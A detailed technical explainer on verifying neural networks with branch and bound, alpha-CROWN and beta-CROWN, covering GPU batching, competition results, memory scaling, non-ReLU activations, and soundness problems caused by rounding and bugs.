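To split an unstable ReLU with input z, the verifier creates two cases, z ≥ 0 and z < 0. It sets the lower bound l to 0 in the first and the upper bound u to 0 in the second. The ReLU is then stable in both cases, so its relaxation error disappears. Every input belongs to one of the cases, so a property that holds in both holds for all inputs.

Suppose the task is to prove that y stays below 2 in the example network. Splitting z₁ gives these upper bounds:

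- **z₁ on:** h₁ is x₁ + x₂, and the chord for h₂ gives y ≤ x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1.1, which is at most 2.6.
- **z₁ off:** h₁ is 0, and the same chord gives y ≤ 1.1 − 0.5x₂, which is at most 1.6.

The worse of the two is still 2.6, so the overall bound has not moved. It comes from the input (1, 1), where z₂ is 0 but its chord allows h₂ to be 1. Still, the split has made progress, because the verifier has finished with the case where z₁ is off. It only needs to split z₂ in the other case:

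- **Both on:** y = 1.5x₁ + 0.1, which is at most 1.6.
- **z₁ on, z₂ off:** y = 0.5x₁ + x₂ + 0.1, which is at most 1.6.

All three remaining cases have a bound of 1.6, the true maximum. Splitting both ReLUs in every branch would have produced four cases, and splitting n unstable ReLUs can produce 2ⁿ. Branch and bound is practical only if the bounds are tight enough to settle most cases after a few splits.

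Xu and colleagues split ReLUs rather than the input box because, according to earlier work they cite, the computation for splitting the input box grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of them. Splitting the input box works well for problems with a handful of inputs, such as aircraft collision avoidance.

### Thousands of cases on one GPU

The search in the 2020 verifier works as follows, for a property that requires f to be non-negative:

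1. Optimise the slopes for the whole input set. If the lower bound on f is high enough, stop.
2. Take a batch of open cases and choose one unstable ReLU to split in each.
3. Compute bounds for all the new cases together, optimising the slopes separately for each case.
4. Discard the cases in which the bound proves the property, and keep the others open.
5. Return to step 2 until no open cases remain or the verifier finds a counterexample.

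At any point in the search, the lowest bound among the cases is a sound bound for the whole input set. Wang and colleagues also look for counterexamples by running the network on the input that minimises each case's linear bound. If f is negative at that input, the property is false.

Step 3 suits a GPU because the cases differ only in their slopes and in which ReLUs the verifier has fixed, so one matrix multiplication can carry the coefficients for a whole batch back through a layer. A batch of 4,096 bounds can cover both halves of 2,048 different splits, or every combination of 12 splits within one case.

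Memory limits the batch size. Xu and colleagues used batches of 200 to 400 on a GTX 1080 Ti. A year later, Wang and colleagues used batches of up to 4,096 for some small CIFAR-10 networks on an RTX 3090, but only 8 for a residual network.

Which ReLU is split in step 2 also matters. BaBSR, an earlier verifier that bounds each case with a linear program, gives each unstable ReLU a score that estimates how much splitting it would improve the bound. Xu and colleagues kept this rule. A later rule, filtered smart branching, takes the few ReLUs with the best scores, computes the bounds that would follow from splitting each one, and splits the one that gives the best bound. It takes more computation per split but can need far fewer splits.

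The order in which the verifier takes up the cases matters much less. Zhou and colleagues point out that cases in an ordinary search share no information, so the order does not affect the total time. (This applies when the property holds. If it is false, a lucky order can reach a counterexample sooner.)

### Why splitting every ReLU is not enough

Xu and colleagues showed that branch and bound may fail to give the exact answer even after the verifier has split every unstable ReLU. At that point, the network is linear in each case and no relaxation error is left.

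Their counterexample has one input x in [−1, 1] and two ReLUs that both receive x. The output is

f = max(0, x) − max(0, x)

which is always 0, so the property f ≥ 0 holds. Splitting both ReLUs gives four cases:

| First ReLU | Second ReLU | f | Lower bound over [−1, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | x − x = 0 | 0 |
| off | off | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| on | off | x − 0 = x | −1 |
| off | on | 0 − x = −x | −1 |

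The last two cases are impossible, because x would have to be both negative and at least 0. The backward pass doesn't detect this, because it uses each condition only to decide whether the ReLU outputs z or 0, and ignores it when minimising over the input box. The overall bound is therefore −1 with no ReLU left to split, so branch and bound with alpha-CROWN alone is incomplete.

Linear programming solves this problem. Once every ReLU is fixed, the case conditions are linear inequalities in x, so a linear program can check whether any input satisfies them all. Here it would discard both impossible cases and leave a bound of 0. Xu and colleagues proved that the search becomes complete if a linear program checks every fully split case.

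Because linear programs are slow, the verifier uses them only when the number of open cases reaches 12,000. If a linear program settles a case, the verifier next tries the parent case it was split from. Settling the parent removes all the cases below it at once.

### Beta: putting the conditions into the bound

Wang and colleagues found a way to use the conditions without a linear-programming solver. Their method, beta-CROWN, gives each condition a multiplier β, which must be at least 0:

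- If the case assumes z ≥ 0, then −βz is never positive, so f ≥ f − βz.
- If the case assumes z < 0, then βz is never positive, so f ≥ f + βz.

In the impossible case where the first ReLU is off and the second is on, f is −x. Adding βx for the first condition gives

f ≥ −x + βx = (β − 1)x

The minimum over [−1, 1] is −|β − 1|. With β = 0 this is the old bound of −1, and with β = 1 it is 0, which proves the property in this case. By symmetry, a multiplier of 1 on the first condition proves the property when the first ReLU is on and the second is off.

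In a deeper network, the verifier adds these terms during the backward pass. Let B⁽ᵏ⁾ be a row with −β for each neuron of layer k that the case fixes on, β for each one it fixes off, and 0 for the rest. The matrix recursion becomes

A⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ = (A⁽ᵏ⁾D⁽ᵏ⁾ + B⁽ᵏ⁾)W⁽ᵏ⁾

and the constant c also gains B⁽ᵏ⁾b⁽ᵏ⁾. This adds little computation to each pass. Gradient steps adjust the slopes and the multipliers together, clipping any negative multiplier to 0. Wang and colleagues took 20 steps with Adam, using initial step sizes of 0.1 for alpha and 0.05 for beta. Any permitted values give a sound bound, as with alpha alone.

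### Beta in cases that can occur

Ignoring the conditions also loosens the bounds in cases that do contain inputs. The example network's lower bound shows how much. Alpha-CROWN proves y ≥ 0.1 without any splitting. If the verifier splits both unstable ReLUs, it gets these bounds:

| z₁, z₂ | y | Lower bound without beta | Best multipliers for z₁, z₂ | Lower bound with beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
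| on, on | 1.5x₁ + 0.1 | −1.4 | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.1 |
| on, off | 0.5x₁ + x₂ + 0.1 | −1.4 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.1 |
| off, on | 0.5x₁ − x₂ + 0.1 | −1.4 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.1 |
| off, off | −0.5x₁ + 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.1 |

Without beta, splitting makes the bound much worse, although the formula for y is exact in every row. When both ReLUs are on, for example, x₁ can't be negative, but the backward pass still evaluates the bound at x₁ = −1.

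The multipliers recover the tightness lost in the split. Subtracting 0.75z from the z that an active ReLU contributes leaves 0.25z, and adding 0.25z to the 0 that an inactive one contributes also gives 0.25z. Alpha-CROWN found this same lower line for the unsplit problem, so the bound in every case is at least as tight as the unsplit one.

### How beta makes the search complete

Beta can also show that a case is impossible. Change the second ReLU's input in the counterexample to x − 0.1, and again take the case where the first ReLU is off and the second is on. It now requires x < 0 and x ≥ 0.1, and f is 0.1 − x. With multipliers β₁ and β₂ on the two conditions, the bound is the minimum of

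0.1 − x + β₁x − β₂(x − 0.1)

Setting β₁ = 1 + β₂ cancels x and leaves 0.1(1 + β₂), which grows without limit as β₂ increases. A lower bound can do this only if no input satisfies the conditions. The verifier discards any case with a positive bound, so it doesn't need a separate check that the case is impossible.

The best slopes and multipliers give the same bound as the LP with the case conditions included. When the verifier has split every unstable ReLU, no slopes remain, and the bound is a concave function of the multipliers. Gradient steps sized by a line search then make the bound converge to the network's exact minimum output in that case. Wang and colleagues used this to prove that branch and bound with beta-CROWN is complete without an LP solver.

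The proof covers the worst case, where the verifier has to split every ReLU. In most real problems, according to the paper, it finishes or runs out of time before then. With only 20 gradient steps, it can also fail to detect that some cases are impossible. Splitting those cases further takes extra time but doesn't make any answer wrong.

### The slopes' share of the 2020 speed-up

Xu and colleagues replaced the linear programs in BaBSR with slope optimisation, and they also bounded cases in batches. They tested each change on three CIFAR-10 networks called Base, Wide and Deep, which have between 3,172 and 6,244 ReLUs each. Each property states that a particular wrong label can't outscore the correct one within a given ℓ∞ distance of the input. For Base, a property counts as easy if BaBSR solved it within 800 seconds and as hard if it needed more than 2,400.

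The table gives the average time per property in seconds, with a limit of one hour.

| Method | Base, easy | Base, medium | Base, hard | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR | 522 | 1,335 | 2,875 | 3,326 | 2,855 |
| Batches, unoptimised slopes | 587 | 1,470 | 3,014 | 3,457 | 2,999 |
| Optimised slopes, no batches | 94 | 362 | 1,384 | 737 | 287 |
| Optimised slopes and batches | 11.9 | 42 | 634 | 375 | 82 |

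Batching with unoptimised slopes was slower than BaBSR on every set. Bounding hundreds of cases at once doesn't help if the bounds are too loose to settle them. Optimised slopes beat BaBSR even when the verifier handled one split at a time.

The last row lets us estimate the effect of each change separately. On the easy properties, optimising the slopes made the batched verifier about 50 times faster, cutting its time from 587 to 11.9 seconds. Batching made the verifier with optimised slopes 8 times faster, cutting its time from 94 to 11.9 seconds. The slopes therefore mattered more, but most of the benefit of batching depended on them. The total speedup over BaBSR was a factor of 44, which isn't the product of these two factors because BaBSR bounds its cases in a different way.

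On the hard properties, the combined speed-up was only 4.5 times. This probably underestimates the gain because of the time limit, since BaBSR timed out on 35% of these properties and the new verifier on 13%.

The new verifier was faster than BaBSR because it spent less time on each branch, even though it examined more of them. On the easy properties it averaged 2,589 branches at about 5 milliseconds each, while BaBSR averaged 585 at 0.9 seconds each.

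Lagrangian decomposition also produced bounds of this quality quickly. A verifier that used it on a GPU, with BaBSR's splitting rule, averaged 15.7 seconds on the easy properties and 628 on the hard ones, almost the same as the new verifier. Alpha-CROWN had a clearer advantage on the Deep network, taking 82 seconds compared with 230 for the decomposition method.

### Separating beta from better branching

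A year later, Wang and colleagues tested beta-CROWN on 100 properties for each of the same three networks. The table gives average times and the share of properties that timed out after an hour.

| Verifier | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 verifier | 695 s, 17% | 496 s, 9% | 106 s, 1% |
| Beta-CROWN, BaBSR's splitting rule | 226 s, 6% | 118 s, 3% | 6.1 s, 0% |
| Beta-CROWN, filtered smart branching | 118 s, 3% | 78 s, 2% | 5.7 s, 0% |

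The last two rows differ only in how the verifier chooses which ReLU to split. On Base, the better rule nearly halved the time and cut the average number of branches from about 510,000 to 208,000.

The first two rows do not isolate the effect of beta. Wang and colleagues took the 2020 verifier's times from its developers' report, so the hardware may have differed. They also say their new code lets the optimiser adjust more slopes and is better implemented overall.

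A separate experiment isolates alpha and beta more reliably. It used the new code and filtered smart branching throughout, and optimised only the slopes, only the multipliers, or both:

| Optimised | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha only | 164 s | 149 s | 8.6 s |
| Beta only | 163 s | 89 s | 8.4 s |
| Both | 118 s | 78 s | 5.7 s |

Adding beta to alpha cut the time by 28% to 48%, while adding alpha to beta cut it by 12% to 32%. Beta may have the larger effect because, once the verifier has split many ReLUs, fewer slopes are left to optimise and there are more conditions to use. On Base, beta and the better splitting rule explain only part of the fall from 695 to 118 seconds. The rest presumably comes from the other changes to the code and faster hardware.

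### Verified accuracy in 2021

Branch and bound gives a sound bound even when stopped early, so Wang and colleagues also ran it with a short time limit and compared it with incomplete verifiers, including PRIMA, which relaxes several ReLUs together. They used the same images and perturbation sizes as in their comparison with linear programs, described earlier.

The table gives verified accuracy for three adversarially trained networks. The last row is the highest accuracy that an attack leaves possible.

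| Method | MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix | CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN | 1.0% | 23.5% | 21.5% |
| Alpha-CROWN, no splitting | 14.0% | 25.0% | 21.5% |
| PRIMA | 44.5% | 37.5% | 38.0% |
| Branch and bound with alpha | 66.0% | 33.0% | 38.5% |
| Branch and bound with alpha and beta | 70.5% | 41.5% | 46.5% |
| Limit from attack | 76.5% | 53.0% | 65.0% |

On the MNIST network, splitting raised alpha-CROWN's verified accuracy by 52 percentage points, and beta added another 4.5. On CNN-B-Adv, splitting added 17 points and beta 8. On CNN-A-Mix, splitting added 8 points and beta 8.5. Branch and bound without beta did worse than PRIMA on that network.

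The full method took 21 seconds per image on the MNIST network, compared with 136 for PRIMA. A semidefinite-programming method took more than 20 hours per image and verified 43.4% of images. But PRIMA was faster on CNN-A-Mix, taking 34 seconds per image compared with 50 for the full method.

On some networks, branch and bound with beta verified almost every image that could be robust. On a small convolutional MNIST network, it verified 72.7% of 1,000 images, compared with 15.8% for CROWN and 59.8% for PRIMA, and the attack showed that at most 73.2% could be robust. On CNN-B-Adv, the gap between verified accuracy and the upper bound from the attack was still 18.5 points. Cutting planes later narrowed it, raising verified accuracy to 54.5% in tests by Zhou and colleagues.

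### Results in VNN-COMP 2025 and 2026

Alpha-beta-CROWN combines these techniques with cutting planes and, since 2025, with Clip-and-Verify. It won the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition in 2025 and 2026 (Kaulen et al.; Ladner et al.).

The organisers run every tool on cloud machines of equal cost. The people who propose a benchmark set a time limit for each instance, and speed within that limit doesn't affect the points. On each benchmark, the tool with the most points gets a score of 100, and the others get scores in proportion to their points. The final score is the sum of these benchmark scores, so a benchmark with 12 instances counts as much as one with 1,080. Benchmarks enter the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for them, and the others go into an extended track.

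The 2025 report gives two sets of scores because the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and narrowly satisfy it on another. One set accepts only exact violations, and the other allows an error of 0.000001. The table lists the top three tools.

| Contest | Benchmarks | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 regular, exact | 16 | Alpha-beta-CROWN, 1,566.9 | NeuralSAT, 1,430.2 | PyRAT, 1,228.4 |
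| 2025 regular, with tolerance | 16 | Alpha-beta-CROWN, 1,600.0 | NeuralSAT, 1,360.1 | PyRAT, 1,218.5 |
| 2026 regular | 24 | Alpha-beta-CROWN, 2,344.0 | Vibecheck, 2,278.6 | PyRAT, 1,813.6 |
| 2026 extended | 6 | Alpha-beta-CROWN, 600.0 | Vibecheck, 574.0 | PyRAT, 478.0 |

A score of 1,600 on 16 benchmarks means that alpha-beta-CROWN had or tied for the best result on every one. The same is true of its 600 points in the 2026 extended track.

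The lead was much smaller in the 2026 regular track, with 3,373 instances and 13 tools. Alpha-beta-CROWN solved 3,164 instances, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, and gave one incorrect answer. Vibecheck solved 3,108 and had no answers marked incorrect. NeuralSAT came fourth with 1,725.5 points. It solved 2,637 instances, only 42 fewer than PyRAT, but the organisers counted 94 of its answers as incorrect or missing a valid counterexample, and each of these cancels the points from 15 correct answers.

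### Which rivals optimise slopes

Vibecheck, the new runner-up, also optimises ReLU slopes in the style of alpha-CROWN, and combines this with zonotopes, mixed-integer programming and its own GPU-based branch and bound. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Bright, which came seventh, implements GPU bound propagation based on the alpha-CROWN and beta-CROWN papers.

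The techniques listed for PyRAT and NeuralSAT do not include slope optimisation. PyRAT uses zonotopes and splits either inputs or ReLUs. NeuralSAT combines bounds on the network with clause learning, a technique from logic solvers that records which combinations of on/off choices have failed.

The contest compares whole tools, so the scores don't show how much each technique contributes. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, comes closest to testing alpha-CROWN on its own. It searches for counterexamples with an attack, then tries CROWN and alpha-CROWN, and never splits the problem into cases. In 2026 it came ninth with 665.3 points.

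SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples, not far below alpha-beta-CROWN's 1,182, but only 544 proofs compared with 1,982. Part of this difference arises because SuperSimple took part in 17 benchmarks and alpha-beta-CROWN in 24, according to the organisers. SuperSimple also ran without a GPU. Even so, the gap in proofs fits the 2021 results, in which alpha-CROWN verified far fewer images without branch and bound than with it.

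Some robustness problems remain hard even for the winner, alpha-beta-CROWN. For one 2026 benchmark, the proposers first ran it on 60,000 properties of six image classifiers trained to be easy to certify. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per property, it left 2,994 unsolved, including 14% of the properties for one network.

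## Cost, network size, other activation functions and rounding

### What one run costs

New slopes change the hidden-layer bounds as well as the output bound, so each gradient step of alpha-CROWN repeats CROWN's whole calculation. LeCates and Wu explain that Luna clears the previous bounds at every step and recomputes them.

Each step also has to compute the derivative. Since the weights don't change, automatic differentiation needs about one extra matrix product for each matrix product in the pass, which roughly doubles the work. T steps therefore take around 2T times as much computation as CROWN, or about 40 times for 20 steps. Luna optimises the lower and upper bounds in separate runs, which doubles the total again.

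A verifier can avoid most of this computation by keeping the hidden-layer bounds fixed. Each optimisation step then repeats only the pass for the output, which is a small part of the total in a wide network.

On small networks, alpha-CROWN spends more time on fixed overhead than on arithmetic. In *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification*, Chevalier, Starkenburg and Dvijotham (2025) ran 300 steps of alpha-CROWN on random networks with four hidden layers. The runs took 37 seconds on average with 5 neurons per layer and 83 seconds with 1,000. The arithmetic in the hidden layers' matrix products grows with the cube of the width, so it can't account for most of the 37 seconds.

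### What fills the memory

A GPU has to hold the weights, the coefficient matrices and the slopes. It also has to keep intermediate results from each pass until it has computed the derivative.

To bound every neuron in a layer, the backward pass needs one row of coefficients per neuron. With 8,192 neurons per layer, each coefficient matrix has 67 million entries and takes 268 MB in 32-bit arithmetic, as much as the weights between two such layers. The cases in a batch can share the weights, but each needs its own coefficients.

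During branch and bound, the slopes can take up far more memory than the weights, because each case has its own slope for every unstable neuron and every quantity to bound. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, measured this on an MNIST network with six layers of 256 neurons. The weights took up 1.5 MB, and the slopes about 1.5 GB with 4,096 cases per batch. A vision transformer with 75,000 parameters needed about 1 GB at its peak.

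### Spreading the computation over several GPUs

Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two methods that developers use to train large models on several GPUs:

- **Tensor parallelism** splits both the weights and the coefficient matrices between the GPUs. Each GPU does part of every matrix product.
- **Fully sharded data parallelism** splits only the stored weights. The GPUs put together the full weights of one layer at a time, use them, and then discard them.

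The table gives peak memory on one GPU and on each of two GPUs. The first three tests used CROWN with fixed slopes, and the last two used optimised slopes.

| Network | Method | One GPU | Each of two GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hidden layer of 262,144 neurons | Tensor parallelism | 26.8 GB | 13.5 GB |
| 4 layers of 8,192 neurons | Fully sharded | 14.8 GB | 9.8 GB |
| 8 layers of 4,096 neurons | Fully sharded | 16.7 GB | 10.2 GB |
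| 6 layers of 256 neurons, with branch and bound | Fully sharded | 1.54 GB | 1.54 GB |
| Large CIFAR-100 residual network | Fully sharded | 4.61 GB | 4.64 GB |

Tensor parallelism saved the most memory but gave looser bounds on deeper networks, because the implementation uses interval arithmetic for hidden neurons inside the split layers. On MNIST networks with 256 neurons per layer, the bounds matched the single-GPU ones almost exactly for two layers, but were up to 5.6 looser for four layers and up to 792 looser for six.

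Full sharding gave exactly the same bounds as a single GPU. But it saved no memory once the slopes took up most of it, because it doesn't split the slopes. Vorobyov and Ilyushin name splitting them as the next step. They measured memory but not running time, so their results don't show how much communication between GPUs slows the verifier down.

The widest network in these tests has about 1.07 billion weights, but it is unusually easy to bound because it has only one hidden layer, so interval arithmetic already gives exact pre-activation bounds. Benchmark networks are usually much smaller. The largest in LeCates and Wu's tests has 67 million parameters, and their CIFAR-100 classifiers have 2.5 to 3.8 million. Today's large language models have hundreds of billions of weights or more, in dozens of layers. More memory alone would not be enough to handle models that large, because the number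 of multiplications grows quickly with width and the bounds tend to loosen with depth.

### auto_LiRPA and Luna compared

Most researchers run alpha-CROWN through auto_LiRPA, which uses the machine-learning library PyTorch. Alpha-beta-CROWN adds attacks, cutting planes, and branch and bound to auto_LiRPA. According to LeCates and Wu, NeuralSAT also gets its bounds from auto_LiRPA, although NeuralSAT's contest description doesn't mention slope optimisation.

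Luna, from March 2026, is the first C++ implementation of alpha-CROWN, so verifiers written in C++ can call it without starting Python. It supports fewer operations than auto_LiRPA and optimises slopes only for ReLUs.

Its developers compared the two programs on 11 of the 16 regular benchmarks from the 2025 contest, with 20 steps each. The table gives results for five of these benchmarks on an A100 GPU. Width is the average distance between the upper and lower bounds, so smaller is better.

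| Benchmark | Width, Luna | Width, auto_LiRPA | Time, Luna | Time, auto_LiRPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (acasxu) | 863.7 | 879.3 | 3.9 s | 13.1 s |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 4.23 | 4.23 | 13.3 s | 25.4 s |
| Image classifiers (cora) | 12,073 | 12,068 | 5.3 s | 11.9 s |
| Controller approximation (linearizenn) | 43.4 | 48.4 | 5.0 s | 11.9 s |
| Two-level lattice networks (tllverifybench) | 293 | 303 | 14.5 s | 21.2 s |

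Luna's bounds were tighter on six of the 11 benchmarks, equal on four and slightly looser on one. Luna was 1.5 to 3.8 times as fast.

Start-up time explains much of the difference on small networks. On two tiny test networks, where the analysis takes almost no time, Luna took 0.53 seconds and auto_LiRPA took about 4.8. A complete verifier starts once and then bounds thousands of cases, so it would gain less from a fast start. But on the CIFAR-100 classifiers the difference was 12 seconds, so Luna must also be faster at the analysis. The gap was wider without a GPU. With a limit of 300 seconds, Luna finished 170 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances and auto_LiRPA finished 100.

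Both programs took at least twice as long with a GPU as without one on the collision-avoidance networks, which have only about 13,000 parameters. The two sets of tests ran on different machines, so the GPU may not be the only reason for the slowdown.

### Sigmoid: choosing a tangent point

Alpha-CROWN can optimise the lines for any activation function that has more than one valid pair of them. With a ReLU, only the lower line can move. With the sigmoid function,

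σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

both lines can have some freedom. The curve rises from 0 to 1, bending upwards for negative z and downwards for positive z.

Suppose z is in [0, 2]. The curve bends downwards there, so the chord lies below it and is the best lower line. Any tangent lies above the curve, so the upper line can touch it at any point d between 0 and 2:

σ(z) ≤ σ(d) + σ′(d)(z − d)

where σ′(d) is the slope of the curve at d. The best d depends on the rest of the network, as the best alpha does for a ReLU. For example, suppose the task is to find an upper bound on σ(z) − 0.15z, where the second term comes from other neurons.

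| Tangent point d | Upper line | Upper bound on σ(z) − 0.15z |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25z + 0.5 | 0.700 |
| 1 | 0.197z + 0.534 | 0.628 |
| 1.49 | 0.15z + 0.593 | 0.593 |
| 2 | 0.105z + 0.671 | 0.671 |

The true maximum is 0.593, so d = 1.49 gives the exact bound. Gradient steps can find this value. If they start from d = 1, the worst input is z = 2. A tangent taken closer to z = 2 is lower there, so the step increases d. At d = 1.49 the tangent has slope 0.15, which cancels the other term, and the bound can't improve further.

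When the interval crosses zero, not every tangent to the sigmoid is a valid bound. On [−2, 2], the tangent at 0 is 0.25z + 0.5, which is not a valid upper bound because it equals 0 at z = −2, where the sigmoid is about 0.12. The upper line must touch the curve at d ≥ 0.92 to stay above it on the whole interval, and by symmetry the lower line must touch it at d ≤ −0.92. These limits depend on l and u, so the verifier has to recalculate them whenever the pre-activation bounds change, whereas the range for a ReLU's alpha is always 0 to 1.

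Chevalier and colleagues optimise the slope of the tangent instead of its position. They derive a formula that gives the intercept directly from the slope, so each line has one adjustable number. In the example, a slope of 0.15 gives an intercept of 0.593. Their method, α-sig, calculates the steepest and shallowest valid slopes for every neuron before the search starts.

One paper compared α-sig with alpha-CROWN on random networks. In one experiment with 1,000 neurons per layer, α-sig's bounds were 0.06% to 0.81% tighter, and it took 10 seconds on average, compared with 83 for alpha-CROWN. With 5 or 10 neurons per layer, α-sig's bounds ranged from 15% tighter to 32% looser. The paper attributes the looser results to the pre-activation bounds, which α-sig took from interval arithmetic and did not improve. Leaving those bounds unimproved probably also explains part of its speed.

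The same approach works for functions of two variables. A product xy has two standard lower planes over a box, and Li and colleagues explain that any weighted average of them is also valid. The weight can then be optimised like alpha. They list sine, tanh, division, softmax and many other operations that alpha-beta-CROWN supports. These let the tool bound the equations of a physical system together with the network that controls it.

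### A decoder for radio images

Le, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, studied a system that sends images by radio and uses a variant of ReLU. One of its two networks turns an image into radio symbols, and the other, the decoder, reconstructs the image from the noisy symbols it receives. They bounded the largest average pixel error the decoder can make, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the noise stays within a given range.

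The decoder uses parametric ReLUs, which return z when z is positive and az when it is negative, where the slope a is learned in training. For a between 0 and 1, the lower line can have any slope from a to 1. On [−2, 2] with a = 0.2, a lower line with slope 0 would be unsound, because the output at z = −2 is −0.4. The upper line again joins the ends of the graph, giving 0.6z + 0.8. Replacing these functions with ordinary ReLUs would have reduced image quality by about 2 decibels.

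The largest decoder has 143,400 parameters. With normal training, its certified error was above 1 at every noise level, which is useless because the error scale ends at 1. Le and colleagues then trained it to react less strongly to changes in its input, which reduced image quality by another 2 decibels. The certified error fell to 0.08 when the signal was 1,000 times as powerful as the noise, and to 0.85 when it was 10 times as powerful.

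Describing the input set more accurately also helped. An error in the receiver's phase estimate rotates all the symbols by the same angle, but giving each symbol its own interval allows them to rotate independently. Le and colleagues added the rotation to the network as an extra first layer, so that one angle applies to all the symbols. With phase errors of up to 10 degrees, this raised the number of proved cases from 19 to 192 out of 350.

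DeepPoly and alpha-CROWN proved the same cases in this test. Optimising the slopes made no difference because alpha-CROWN's starting bound was already good enough in all of them.

Le and colleagues also sent ten images 30 times each between two real radios. The largest error was 0.082, below the certified limit of 0.128. That limit is guaranteed only if the noise stays within a chosen range. The paper gives the example of three standard deviations for each number the decoder receives, which covers 99.7% of the noise in any one number. The largest decoder receives 512 numbers at once, so all of them would stay within that range only about a quarter of the time.

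Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, used alpha-beta-CROWN to find sets of states that an AI-controlled system can never leave once inside. The verifier only accepts boxes as input sets, so they trained a second network to reshape the state space until a box was suitable. They found such sets for all 45 of their test systems, while a method they adapted from earlier work found none.

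### What rounding does to a certificate

The proofs behind alpha-CROWN assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, representable numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million again. If a neuron adds 1, 100 million and −100 million, the exact sum is 1, but a computer that adds from left to right gets 0. Adding the last two numbers first gives 1.

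Rounding errors in the verifier's calculations can invalidate a certificate by producing a lower bound slightly above the true minimum. LeCates and Wu say that Luna's guarantees, like those of other leading tools, hold only if no such errors occur. Outward rounding fixes this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up.

The network also rounds when it runs, so its output can differ from the exact function the verifier analysed. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, proved that interval analysis and similar methods can correctly bound the exact output but fail to bound the output of the deployed network. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable to networks they built to detect the order or precision of the additions, much as the neuron above does, and change their behaviour accordingly.

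Rounding errors are usually much smaller in ordinary networks than in these, which were designed to deceive. They matter most when a margin is close to zero. But the order of additions does vary in practice, because GPUs split long sums between processors and software combines operations to save time. *TAO* (2025) notes that forcing a fixed order slows the network down and takes extra engineering.

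The annual contest has the same difficulty. Its organisers check counterexamples with one fixed version of the software that runs the network. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the results repeatable but can't settle borderline cases for every implementation.

### Bugs and hidden counterexamples

Programming errors can produce much larger mistakes than rounding. In the 2023 contest, the verifier Marabou marked every property in a vision transformer benchmark as proved. The organisers later found that problems with an external solver had made these results unsound. No other tool had found a counterexample, so comparing the tools' answers could not expose the error.

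Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench* to test for such errors. It contains 26 networks in which they planted 206 counterexamples, so they know the corresponding properties are false. They trained each network to misclassify the planted inputs by a small margin and to resist attacks everywhere else. They then removed any instance in which a stronger attack found a counterexample. A verifier that reports a proof of any remaining property must be wrong.

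The benchmark exposed bugs in alpha-beta-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. A version of it has since become part of the contest, and Kaulen and colleagues describe any claimed proof on it as a likely sign of a bug. A verifier that passes the test may still be unsound, because an error may affect only other kinds of network.

Another check is to run the network on sample inputs and see whether every neuron's value lies within its computed bounds. A single value outside its bounds shows that there is an error, even if the final answer is right. ACT, a 2026 contest entrant from the University of New South Wales, does this check automatically.

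### Checking the result independently

A separate program can check an alpha-CROWN result without repeating the search for slopes. It needs the network, the input set and the final slopes, including those used to compute the hidden-layer bounds. It checks that every slope is between 0 and 1, then repeats the bound calculation once with exact fractions or outward rounding.

Any slopes in this range give a valid bound, so the checker can verify the bound without assuming that the optimiser is correct. In the example network, rounding both of the best slopes from 0.25 to 0.2501 would only lower the bound on y from 0.1 to 0.0998.

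*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle in the proof assistant Lean. It treats an external verifier's output as an unproved claim and checks it against a definition of the network in Lean. The same definition can use exact numbers, 32-bit arithmetic or intervals, which makes the differences between them explicit.

TorchLean also addresses errors that occur before verification. Developers usually convert a network to another file format before they verify it, and the conversion can change details such as how a layer pads the edges of an image. The resulting proof may then hold for the converted network but not the original. TorchLean avoids this by using the same definition of the network to run and verify it.

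The proof still doesn't cover the GPU code that runs the network, which George and colleagues treat as an external component not verified in Lean. The module for optimised slopes is also incomplete. According to its documentation, it has a function that clips slopes to the range 0 to 1 but still needs a soundness theorem that combines the ReLU rule with this condition (TorchLean).
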